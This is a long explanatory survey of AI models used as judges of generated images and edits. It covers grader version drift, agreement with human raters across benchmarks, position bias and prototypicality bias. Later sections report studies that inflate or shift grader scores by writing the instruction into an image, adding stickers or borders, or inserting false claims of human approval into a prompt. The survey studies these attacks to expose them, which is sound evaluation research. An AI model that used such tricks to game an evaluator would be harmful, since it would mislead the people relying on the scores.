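A paper that names its grader only as "GPT-4o" does not specify which version it used. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but by 2026 the name "gpt-4o" in its API pointed to a version dated 6 August 2024, according to a model list in the developer forum thread *Deprecation notice*. The same script could therefore have used different models before and after the switch.

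Cloud providers can also replace a model while a program is still using it. Microsoft's list of *model retirements* gave 31 March 2026 as the end date for standard deployments of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with automatic upgrades from 9 March. A laboratory that graded one generator in February and another in April may therefore have used two different graders without changing its code.

Once OpenAI shuts a model down, its standard interface no longer accepts requests for it. Moving to a newer closed model only postpones the problem. According to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. A benchmark that adopted it on release will have been able to use it for about 16 months.

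Suppose an old generator scored 7.4 with the old grader, and a new generator scores 7.7 with a new grader. The new generator may be better, or the new grader may just give higher scores. Telling which requires grading both generators' images with the same model. If the old images weren't saved, they may be impossible to recreate, because the old generator may also have been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 1 December 2026 as the removal date for its older GPT Image models. Researchers who publish their images along with their scores allow others to grade them again later.

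With an open grader, anyone can keep a copy of the weights and run the same model years later. Researchers can also read its word probabilities, which VQAScore and Soft-TIFA need, and nobody can change its refusal policy from outside. The usual argument for closed graders, that they are more accurate, has weakened. RubricRM's 9-billion-parameter models did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sets of pairs, and about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. An open grader still needs suitable hardware, and a fixed copy will not improve as generators do.

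Naming an open model is also not enough to make its scores reproducible. On the text-to-image pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 57.6% in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* and 61.2% in Kan and colleagues' study, probably because the prompts differed. Numerical precision can matter too. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on edits with several reference images, its accuracy was 63.2% in its normal form and 66.3% in a compressed form that stores numbers with fewer digits. To reproduce a score, a reader needs the exact weights and their precision, the full prompt, the temperature, the image order and the rule that turned the replies into numbers.

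## How often each judge agrees with people

The studies described so far used different images, raters and questions, so comparing their figures does not show whether, for example, GPT-4o is a better judge than PickScore. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, from researchers at Meta, tests all the main kinds of automated judge on the same pairs of images, but its percentages depend heavily on how the team chose those pairs.

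### One set of pairs for every judge

For text-to-image generation, the team took prompts from five existing tests and gave them to eight generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1. For editing, they used five editors. They then selected 1,000 pairs for each task:

1. Nine multimodal graders compared every pair twice, with the order of the images reversed the second time. They included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models. If at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed, the team dropped the pair as too easy.
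2. Three professional annotators compared each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generators had made the images.
3. The team dropped pairs on which the three ratings were more than four points apart, the average was near the middle of the scale, or the majority vote was a tie. About half of the annotated pairs survived.

A judge is right when it picks the image that most annotators preferred. Graders see each pair in both orders and both verdicts count, so a grader that always picks the first image scores 50%.

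| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% | – |
| VQAScore | 58.3% | – |
| PickScore | 58.6% | – |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | – |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Agreement among the annotators | 95.3% | 96.3% |

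On these pairs, CLIPScore does no better than chance. VQAScore, PickScore, HPSv3 and GPT-4o are within two points of one another, too close to rank with 1,000 pairs. GPT-5 is ten points ahead of GPT-4o on text-to-image pairs, slightly more than GPT-4o's lead over CLIPScore. The team concludes that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the best current generators.

EditReward, which Wu and colleagues trained on human choices between edits, scores only edits of a single image. On those pairs it agreed with people 67.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for its base model before this training, 66.4% for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B and 74.3% for GPT-5. Training on human choices improved this small model by 9.4 percentage points, but left it 7.1 points below GPT-5.

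### How the choice of pairs shapes the percentages

In the table, Gemini 3 Pro makes five times as many mistakes as a person, but that ratio applies only to pairs chosen in this way.

Dropping easy pairs lowers every judge's accuracy. Suppose a grader is right on 74% of hard pairs and 98% of easy ones. If half of all pairs are easy, its overall accuracy is 86%, but it falls to 74% when the easy pairs are dropped. *ACE-LoRA* (2026), which introduces an editing method, gives an idea of a grader's accuracy without such a filter. It tests a multimodal grader on 90 edits that cover a range of quality. The grader agreed with human experts on which of two edits was better 83% of the time. Agreement ranged from 70% to 95% across six types of edit, but these extremes are uncertain because there were only 15 edits of each type.

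The filter is slightly unfair to the nine graders it used. Suppose the other eight all pick the right image in both orders. If GPT-5 does too, the team drops the pair and GPT-5 gets no credit. If GPT-5 picks the wrong image both times, only 16 of the 18 verdicts agree, so the pair can stay in the test and count against GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro and HPSv3 were not part of the filter, so it did not favor keeping pairs that they alone got wrong. This may explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's four-point lead over GPT-5, and GPT-4o may be somewhat better than HPSv3 after all. The team argues that such a high threshold removes only near-trivial pairs, which should keep the effect small.

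Keeping only pairs with a clear human preference raises the human agreement rate, because it removes many of the pairs people disagreed on. On Pick-a-Pic, which had no such rule, human experts predicted a user's choice only 68% of the time.

Automated judges also agree with people more often when preferences are clear. Kan and colleagues had three experts relabel the text-to-image pairs of GenAI-Bench, an older test, and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. This raised PickScore's accuracy from 70.0% to 79.2%, GPT-5.4's from 64.2% to 74.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to 84.8%. Some of the original pairs had wrong labels or mismatched images, so part of the gain comes from removing errors in the test. About ten points of each judge's apparent error came from these errors or from pairs on which experts differ.

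PickScore beats GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench but trails it by about ten points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The images in GenAI-Bench, the older test, are probably more like those PickScore was trained on.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

Kan and colleagues also tested newer models on the *Multimodal RewardBench 2* pairs, along with their own RubricRM, which writes a rubric for each prompt.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing |
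|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| RubricRM, 4 billion parameters | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |

Open models have nearly caught up with closed ones in this comparison. Qwen3.5-397B is within two points of Gemini on both tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from early 2025, got only 50.4% on the text-to-image pairs. But no judge scores above about 75%, roughly what Gemini 3 Pro already reached in the original study.

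Two rows need caution. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro match the benchmark's own figures for Gemini 3 Pro to the decimal. Kan and colleagues may have reused the older results, in which case the figures don't measure the newer model. GPT-5.4 scores three to five points lower than GPT-5 did in the original study. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at seeing images, so the difference probably comes from the prompt or from how long the model reasoned.

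The way a judge is tested can affect its agreement with people more than the choice of model. In Kan and colleagues' study, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B sees both edits together and agrees with people on 64.4% of the editing pairs. *Think Before You Score* reports 51.4% for the same model, and only 30.9% when it scores each edit separately. A result this far below 50% probably means that the model gave many pairs equal scores, which counted as misses. That paper's trained judge, which also scores images one at a time, reaches 58.2%. RubricRM started from the same base model and reaches 75.4% by comparing the two edits directly.

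Closed graders' scores also vary between papers. On the two-way comparisons in Wu and colleagues' image-editing test, GPT-5 gets 57.5% in their own paper and 73.0% in *Think Before You Score*. Wu and colleagues put random guessing at 26%, so their scoring is stricter than a simple choice between two images. A reader who took one figure from each paper could wrongly conclude that one judge was 15 points better than another.

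### Which pairs are hard to judge

In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, 57.4% of the pairs contain two images from the same generator. These pairs are harder to judge than pairs from different generators because the images tend to share a style and typical faults.

| Judge | Text-to-image, same generator | Text-to-image, different generators | Editing, same editor | Editing, different editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
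| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% | 66.7% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 64.5% | 70.5% |

Someone who wants to rank generators should therefore look at a judge's accuracy in comparing images from different generators, which is four to twelve points higher than its accuracy on images from a single generator. The single-generator figures matter more to a developer who wants a judge to pick the best of several outputs.

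Accuracy also depends on the type of request. These results come from smaller groups of pairs in the same benchmark:

| Request | Pairs | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits with a lot of text, such as making a poster | 114 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| General edits from a set called Emu-Edit | 329 | 60.6% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| Edits that combine several images | 178 | 64.6% | 71.1% | 68.5% |
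| New images that require world knowledge, from WISE | 111 | 52.3% | 66.2% | 71.2% |

Graders do best on edits with a lot of text, probably because a word on a poster is either spelled correctly or not, while improving the mood of a photograph is much more a matter of taste. Combined images are harder to grade because the grader has to track which image each part came from, as GPT-4o's results on ImagenHub also suggested. GPT-4o's score of 52.3% on the WISE prompts casts doubt on WISE's own results, because WISE relied on GPT-4o to grade generators. That score covers only the harder pairs that survived the filter, so GPT-4o may still have separated good generators from bad ones when WISE came out. However, its grades are poor evidence of small differences between today's best generators.

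### Objects, looks and anatomy

An overall preference does not show which qualities a judge can see. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked people to compare the same pairs on six separate qualities as well as overall. The images came from 14 open generators, and the raters were more than 40 AI researchers, each of whom rated over 30 items. The multimodal graders answered on the same five-level scale. These are the Pearson correlations with people's answers:

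| Quality | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested objects | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Arrangement of the objects | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Beauty | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Artefacts | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Style | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Overall | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

PickScore, which gives only an overall score, had a correlation of 0.50 with people's overall preference, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for both HPSv2 and ImageReward, and 0.36 for VQAScore. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of PickScore, 0.18 to 0.16, on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give exactly the same answer after allowing for chance. The two judges are best regarded as tied, and their accuracy on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* was also similar. PickScore is far cheaper to run, so in 2024 there was little reason to prefer GPT-4o for a single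 overall verdict on images like these. However, GPT-4o could also answer questions about particular qualities.

The graders were best at judging whether the requested objects were present, but this was the quality least related to people's overall preference. That preference correlated strongly with all the other qualities, perhaps because both images usually contained the right objects and people decided on looks. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate qualities were only weakly related to one another, while people tended to link some of them, such as anatomy and artefacts. A grader can therefore roughly agree with people overall while weighing the details differently.

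The study has only one human rating for each pair, so it does not measure how well people agree with each other. The raters were AI researchers, but a group of students gave similar ratings, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88.

Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested individual qualities on images with known answers. For anatomy, they used a 3D model of the human body and bent the joints to impossible angles in half of the pictures. A human evaluator could tell which bodies were distorted 78.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model the researchers trained on such pictures reached only 57.6%. GPT-4o correctly judged whether one object was above, below, left or right of another 75.2% of the time, compared with 99% for the human evaluator.

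The graders often called a body impossible when it was merely in an energetic pose, such as kicking a ball. When the researchers had them estimate the joint angles before answering, the estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. The graders could apparently describe a pose without being able to tell whether a body could hold it. The study tested computer-made bodies rather than the melted hands and extra fingers of generated images, and it did not include newer models such as GPT-5. Still, anyone who wants a grader to find anatomical faults should test it on that task first.

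Newer graders have a similar weakness in editing. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* includes 2,251 pairs of edits, each labelled for one quality. The team kept a pair only if all five experts in the final check agreed on which edit was better.

| Judge | Following the instruction | Preservation | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 60.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4% | 59.8% | 48.7% |
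| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 79.6% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7% | 48.5% | 53.4% |
| EditReward | 55.2% | – | 63.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best of these judges at checking whether an edit follows the instruction and the worst at judging visual quality. EditReward is the best on visual quality and the worst on instructions, presumably because it learned from human choices which defects people dislike. Ties probably count as misses here too, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge prefers the uglier image. The five judges can still be compared because they all saw the same pairs, and none did well on everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest overall average on the benchmark, 74.3%, even though it often fails to pick the better-looking edit.

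The wording of the instructions also mattered. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose by about 13 points, with gains on all three qualities, when the team replaced the prompts from *EditScore* with its own.

### Level with people on one test, far behind on another

On the ImagenHub edits, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 40.85 between GPT-5 and human ratings, close to the 41.84 between one person and another. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, GPT-5 scores more than 20 points below people. The two results are compatible because the human figures measure different things.

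ImagenHub kept the images on which raters disagreed. A correlation of about 0.42 between two people means that one person's ratings only roughly predict another's, so a grader can match that level and still make many mistakes. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* kept only pairs on which people mostly agreed and compared the grader with their majority vote.

An example shows how this changes the gap. Suppose that 40% of pairs are clear and 60% are close. Each person picks the better image in 95% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones. A grader picks it in 75% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones.

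| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 90.5% | 50.5% | 66.5% |
| The grader agrees with one person | 72.5% | 50.5% | 59.3% |

The grader is 18 points behind on the clear pairs but only seven points behind on all pairs, because nobody can predict the close ones well. The overall figure shows how well the grader would stand in for one more rater in an ordinary study, while the figure for clear pairs shows how often it misses differences that people can see.

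The images also differ. ImagenHub's edits came from models released by 2023, some of which almost never followed the instruction. Telling those failures from successes is easier than choosing between two good edits by GPT-Image-1.

The ranking of judges changes again on other sets of edits. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 agrees with people more often than GPT-4o does on the GenAI-Bench edits (59.6% to 53.5%) but less often on AURORA-Bench (47.3% to 50.8%). EditReward leads on both, with 65.7% and 63.6%, yet its correlation on ImagenHub is only about 35, lower than that of either GPT model. It was trained to choose between two edits of the same picture, which may help less when it has to score edits of many different pictures on one scale.

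### Expectations that the prompt leaves out

Judges that check an image against its prompt can miss things that people take for granted. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of images that four generators made from prompts about customs in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each image. One prompt describes a couple exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. It does not mention a priest or a sacred fire, but people who know such weddings expect to see them.

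Raters gave less than full marks in about 44% of the alignment ratings. In half of those cases they complained only about things the prompt stated, in 31% only about things it didn't state, and in most of the rest about both. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mainly about missing rituals, dress or settings that the prompt hadn't specified, while those in Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil mostly pointed to mistakes in what it had specified. A checklist made from the prompt would therefore miss more of what matters to the Japanese and Iranian raters.

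GPT-4o, given VIEScore's instructions, had a rank correlation with people of 0.30 on prompt alignment and 0.31 on the overall score, compared with 0.38 and 0.42 between one person and another. UnifiedReward, an open model trained on human judgements, reached 0.31 and 0.28, even though its training did not focus on culture. That is about twice the 0.17 and 0.14 of the model it is based on. CLIPScore consistently agreed poorly with people. All the judges agreed only weakly with people on image quality, and a model built specifically to assess it had a correlation of about zero.

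GPT-4o's scores also agreed with the human raters more than its explanations did. Nayak and colleagues had four language models rate how well the explanations matched the raters' complaints, and the average was 2.19 out of 5. When GPT-4o was given the same guidelines as the raters, this average rose to 2.37 and its correlation with them on alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.32. These gains are small, so clearer instructions account for only part of the gap between GPT-4o and the raters.

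Nayak and colleagues' raters gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with alignment (0.68) than with quality (0.45). Parthasarathy and colleagues found that an image's appearance mattered more than whether it contained the right objects. Nayak and colleagues' raters judged single images, many of which did not follow the prompt, whereas people who compare two images side by side often see two that both follow it.

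A judge that compares an image with its prompt may not measure what people want from the image. In *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, He and Qian (2025) asked 20 Chinese students in Britain to describe distressing experiences, and used GPT-4o to turn 100 descriptions into 400 images. The students rated how far each image would help them express their feelings to others. These ratings had a correlation of just 0.03 with the similarity between the images and their detailed prompts, as measured by embeddings from BLIP-2, a vision-language model.

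### From single pairs to a ranking of generators

Most people who use a judge want to compare generators, not individual images. A judge that is often wrong about single pairs of images can sometimes still identify the better generator.

Let p be the share of pairs in which people prefer generator A's image to generator B's, and let a be the judge's accuracy. If the judge is equally accurate whichever generator made the better image, A's apparent win rate is

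q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5).

If people prefer A 65% of the time and the judge is 60% accurate, q = 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.53. The judge's mistakes have shrunk A's lead over an even split from 15 points to three. A bigger sample makes up for this, but the number of pairs needed for a significant result grows quickly as accuracy falls:

| Judge's accuracy | Apparent win rate | Pairs needed |
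|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | about 43 |
| 80%, like Gemini 3 Pro on different generators | 59% | about 120 |
| 60%, like GPT-4o or HPSv3 | 53% | about 1,070 |
| 51%, like CLIPScore | 50.3% | about 107,000 |

As with arena votes, these are the minimum numbers of comparisons needed. The accuracies come from a test without easy pairs, though, so fewer would probably be enough on ordinary prompts. A thousand automatic comparisons are cheap, so 60% accuracy isn't necessarily a problem in itself.

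The condition is that the judge's errors do not favour one generator. Suppose A's image is better in 65% of pairs, and the judge is right on 50% of those pairs but on 80% of the pairs in which B's is better, perhaps because it is biased towards B's vivid colours. Its overall accuracy is still about 60%. But A's apparent win rate is now 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.395, so B seems to win easily. Collecting more pairs would make this wrong result look more certain.

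A much smaller bias is enough to hide A's lead. If the judge is 60% accurate overall, A and B appear equal when it is right on 57.7% of the pairs where A's image is better and 64.3% of the pairs where B's is. At 80% overall accuracy, the gap would have to be far larger, 73% against 93%. A more accurate judge therefore needs fewer pairs, and it also takes a larger bias to reverse its result.

Such biases could explain why HPSv3 did so poorly at ranking generators by looks in Liang and colleagues' study. Asking the same grader again is unlikely to help. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* found that taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict improved GPT and Gemini models by only about one point and Qwen3-VL models not at all. The models therefore repeat most of their mistakes, though this does not show whether those mistakes favour particular generators.

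Researchers can check for bias by having people label some of the pairs and calculating the judge's accuracy separately for the pairs that A should win, a_A, and those that B should win, a_B. They can then estimate the true win rate:

p = (q + a_B − 1) / (a_A + a_B − 1).

In the example, this gives the correct win rate, (0.395 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.3 = 0.65. But dividing by 0.3 more than triples any error in q. If people label 200 randomly chosen pairs for this purpose, the corrected win rate is uncertain by more than 20 points either way. Estimating the win rate from those 200 human votes alone would reduce the uncertainty to about seven points either way.

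## Biases of multimodal graders in controlled tests

Accuracy figures show how often a grader disagrees with people, but not why. A controlled test changes one thing that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two images, and checks whether the verdict changes.

### How a bias test works

Suppose a grader gives the photograph of the blue car 8 out of 10, then 7 after someone adds a black border. The drop alone doesn't show bias. The border may have covered part of the car, which would justify a lower score, or the grader might have given the original photograph a 7 on a second attempt. A sound test needs evidence that the change didn't affect quality, and a measure of how much scores vary when the same image is graded repeatedly.

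*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) introduces EditJudgeBias, a benchmark of 1,196 real edits from five public collections, including MagicBrush and ImagenHub, and 13 "cues" that should not affect the grader's verdict. One cue swaps the order of two edits. Two add a sentence to the grader's instructions, either praising the edit or naming the model that made it. Six change the whole picture or its frame: stronger colours, more brightness, a warm filter, a black border, a "Reference Image" watermark, and a band showing a word from the instruction. The last four add a red box around the edited area, a magnified inset of it, a caption repeating the instruction, or a small unrelated sticker elsewhere in the picture.

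The graders were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus, and GPT-4o with VIEScore's instructions. They gave each edit 1 to 10 points for following the instruction, for editing quality and for preserving details. The test of these scores works like this:

1. Each grader scores the edits with and without a cue. The size of the effect is the average change, ignoring its direction.
2. The grader scores copies that the researchers have only re-saved as high-quality JPEG files. This gives one noise baseline.
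3. The grader scores 200 unaltered edits a second time, which gives another.
4. A cue counts as having an effect beyond noise only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above both baselines.

To check that the cues had not damaged the edits, three AI models inspected 110 images per cue and people inspected 30. One of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also a grader, so the human check is more independent. The magnified inset did not clearly pass, and Huang and colleagues left it out of their totals.

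The baselines were large. Re-saving the file changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores by 1.5 points or more on average, compared with about 0.3 for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5's scores moved by about one point when it graded the same edit again. Without these baselines, a study could easily have mistaken ordinary noise for an effect of whatever it had changed.

### What moved the scores

The table shows how much each cue changed the instruction-following score on average. None of these cues affects whether the editor did what the user asked.

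| Cue | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-4o with VIEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that earlier reviewers rated the edit highly | +0.45 | +0.44 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.45 |
| Caption repeating the instruction | 0.00 | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.39 |
| Name of the editing model | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Stronger colours | 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
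| Black border | −0.25 | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Red box around the edit | −0.39 | −0.35 | −0.26 | −0.34 | +0.03 |
| Band with a word from the instruction | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| Unrelated sticker | −0.76 | −0.71 | −0.99 | −1.04 | −0.63 |

The invented praise raised all three scores from all five graders. The sticker covered at most 4% of the picture but changed the scores more than any cue applied to the whole picture. The effect of stronger colours never exceeded both baselines. When the graders chose between two edits, stronger colours, the warm filter and the watermark made little difference.

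Some of the lost points may be deserved. Huang and colleagues told their human inspectors to ignore any overlay and decide only whether the requested edit had changed. A grader that also has to score preservation has good reason to deduct points for an unrequested sticker, and preservation scores fell by between 0.45 and 1.71. The researchers acknowledge that they would need human ratings of both versions to separate bias from fair penalties. The drop in instruction-following scores is harder to justify, since a sticker beside the blue car doesn't change the car's color. The invented praise can't be justified this way, because the picture was identical.

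In comparisons of two edits, the added sentence claimed that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of them. Every grader's agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points when that was the edit people had actually rejected, and rose by 4 to 26 points when it was the one they had preferred. Researchers are unlikely to make up such a claim, but a grader's instructions might include earlier scores or another grader's verdict, which could have a similar effect.

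Other cues also made the graders agree less with human ratings. Of 34 statistically significant changes in rank correlation, 33 were decreases. The red box lowered the correlation most consistently. VIEScore's correlation with human ratings fell by 0.14 on one collection and by 0.21 on ImagenHub. A developer might well draw such a box to help a grader find a small edit, so its effect is worth testing first.

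These shifts can change a ranking. Huang and colleagues added the band of text to the output of one editor at a time and left the other 16 editors' output unchanged. The affected editor moved by 1.5 to 3.6 places on average, and the top-ranked editor changed under all five graders. On ImagenHub, with eight editors, the average move was less than one place and the top-ranked editor stayed the same.

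### Position bias

A grader can be highly repeatable and still depend on the order of the images. Swapping the order of the two edits reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, while repeating the same query reversed only 10.5%. The other graders were less sensitive to order. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs, GPT-5.5 on 85%, Kimi K2.5 on 80% and VIEScore on 69%. Across the five graders, repeated queries reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-32B, the model GenArena uses. It reversed 45.5% of its verdicts after a swap and 1.2% on a repeated query.

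Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least affected by presentation order, but its scores for single edits varied the most, so a grader that is consistent when comparing edits may not be consistent when scoring them individually.

Zhu and colleagues measured position bias in six open models, using comparisons their designers had made of posters, logos and similar work. The first column below shows the share of pairs on which a model picked the same position before and after the two images swapped places. The last column counts each of those pairs as half right.

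| Model | Same position in both orders | Accuracy when both orders agree on an image | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 87% | 65.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A grader that chose at random would pick the same position on half of the pairs. Rates of 44% or 46% are therefore weak evidence of position bias, and may only mean that the model was often guessing. Kimi-VL's 87% is far too high for guessing to explain.

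Larger Qwen models had less position bias but were hardly more accurate. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which the most biased models perceive the designs better when they give consistent verdicts. A selection effect seems a simpler explanation. A model that nearly always picks the same position will deviate only when one design is obviously better, so its consistent verdicts cover the easiest pairs.

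Vaguer questions can also increase position bias. For the same kind of brief, Qwen3-VL-4B picked the same position on 90% of pairs when judging colour harmony, the criterion on which the designers agreed least, and on 53% when judging overall preference.

Strong closed models can be badly affected too. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports accuracy on HPDv3, the test pairs published with HPSv3, in their original order and with every pair swapped:

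| Grader | Original order | Swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 76.6% |

The original order must usually place the preferred image in the position these graders tend to choose. If the preferred image had come first in half of the pairs, swapping the order would have helped on some pairs and hurt on others, and overall accuracy would barely have changed. Testing the graders only in the original order would have overstated their accuracy by 15 to 17 points.

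A gap of 30 points also means that the verdict depended on order for at least 30% of the pairs, a much larger share than for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash on edits. The two studies used different model versions, prompts and images, and only the edit graders are known to have been allowed to declare a tie, so position bias measured in one study can't be assumed to apply to another.

### Changes that raise a score

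Most of the visual cues in EditJudgeBias lowered scores. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that raise scores without improving the match between image and prompt. Their test set, FRAME, has 500 DALL-E 3 images, with 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. To get poor matches, they altered parts of some prompts before generating the images. The original prompt might ask for three flamingos in a meadow, while DALL-E 3 was asked for four in a rainforest. People rated how well each image matched its original prompt, giving an average of only 2.57 out of 5.

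The team tested eight manipulations. Three added text to the image: the whole instruction, one keyword from it, or the phrase "Reference Image". The other five drew boxes around objects, increased brightness, changed contrast, added a black border, or applied a beauty filter to faces. All eight graders, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave inflated scores to manipulated images in every category. Adding the whole instruction inflated scores most consistently. For example, an image with one balloon could gain points just because it contained the words "two hot air balloons".

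Larger models did not reliably resist manipulation better than smaller ones, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes resisted it better than GPT-4o. Combining several manipulations strengthened the effect. Graders that compared two images were also vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues point out that Hwang and colleagues did not verify that the manipulations left quality unchanged. This matters more for brightening than for the written instruction. Brightening a dark picture may reveal an object that was hard to see, and a higher score would then be correct. But writing on a picture of one balloon does not add a second balloon, so the result for the written instruction is convincing even without the check.

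EditJudgeBias only partly reproduces that result. Its caption, which also repeats the instruction, raised GPT-4o's score for following the instruction by 0.39 points but left GPT-5.5's unchanged. Newer graders may be harder to fool this way, or graders of edits may treat the caption as an unrequested change because they can see that the original photograph had none. Testing the newer models on FRAME would help separate the two explanations.

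### Typical images and correct ones

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether judges choose a familiar-looking image over a correct one. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal to most people, but gets the branch wrong. A judge fails if it scores the cat picture at least as high as the cockroach picture.

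The test has 45,400 such pairs, covering animals, objects and people. In the pictures of people, "typical" means the person fits a social stereotype, for example about nationality and wealth. The error is always in something other than the main subject, such as the number of stones or the position of a lamp. Two vision models checked each picture against its description, and the correct and incorrect pictures had almost the same image quality on two standard measures. However, a person who reviewed 900 images disagreed with the models' decision to keep or reject an image 14% of the time, so some pairs are probably faulty.

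Roy and colleagues report that every kind of automated judge often fails, while people's choices were more faithful to the prompt. In a published example, the prompt describes an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. CLIP, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and VQAScore all preferred the wrong picture. Replacing a multimodal grader with a similarity score or a preference-trained scorer would therefore not avoid the problem.

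A judge that could not count, but had no bias toward cats over cockroaches, would still choose the wrong picture about half the time, so a failure on this test does not always indicate a bias toward typical images. To show that bias, failure rates need to be well above 50%, or higher than on pairs with equally typical subjects. If a judge does have the bias, a generator that draws a cat or dog whenever a prompt says "animal" has an advantage over one that offers more variety.

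### Leniency and missed defects

The checks behind EditJudgeBias also show that a model can be good at spotting visible damage but poor at noticing that a requested change is missing. Before relying on AI models to inspect the cues, Huang and colleagues tested them on edits they had deliberately damaged, either by blurring the edited area or by changing it partly or fully back to the original. GPT-4o-mini noticed most of the blurred edits but only about 3% of those that were completely undone. Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed around nine in ten of the completely undone edits, but only about half of those undone by a quarter.

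Several studies have found lenient grading of written answers about images. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score such answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the picture with a black one. If the score falls from y to ŷ, the drop as a share of the largest possible drop is

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1).

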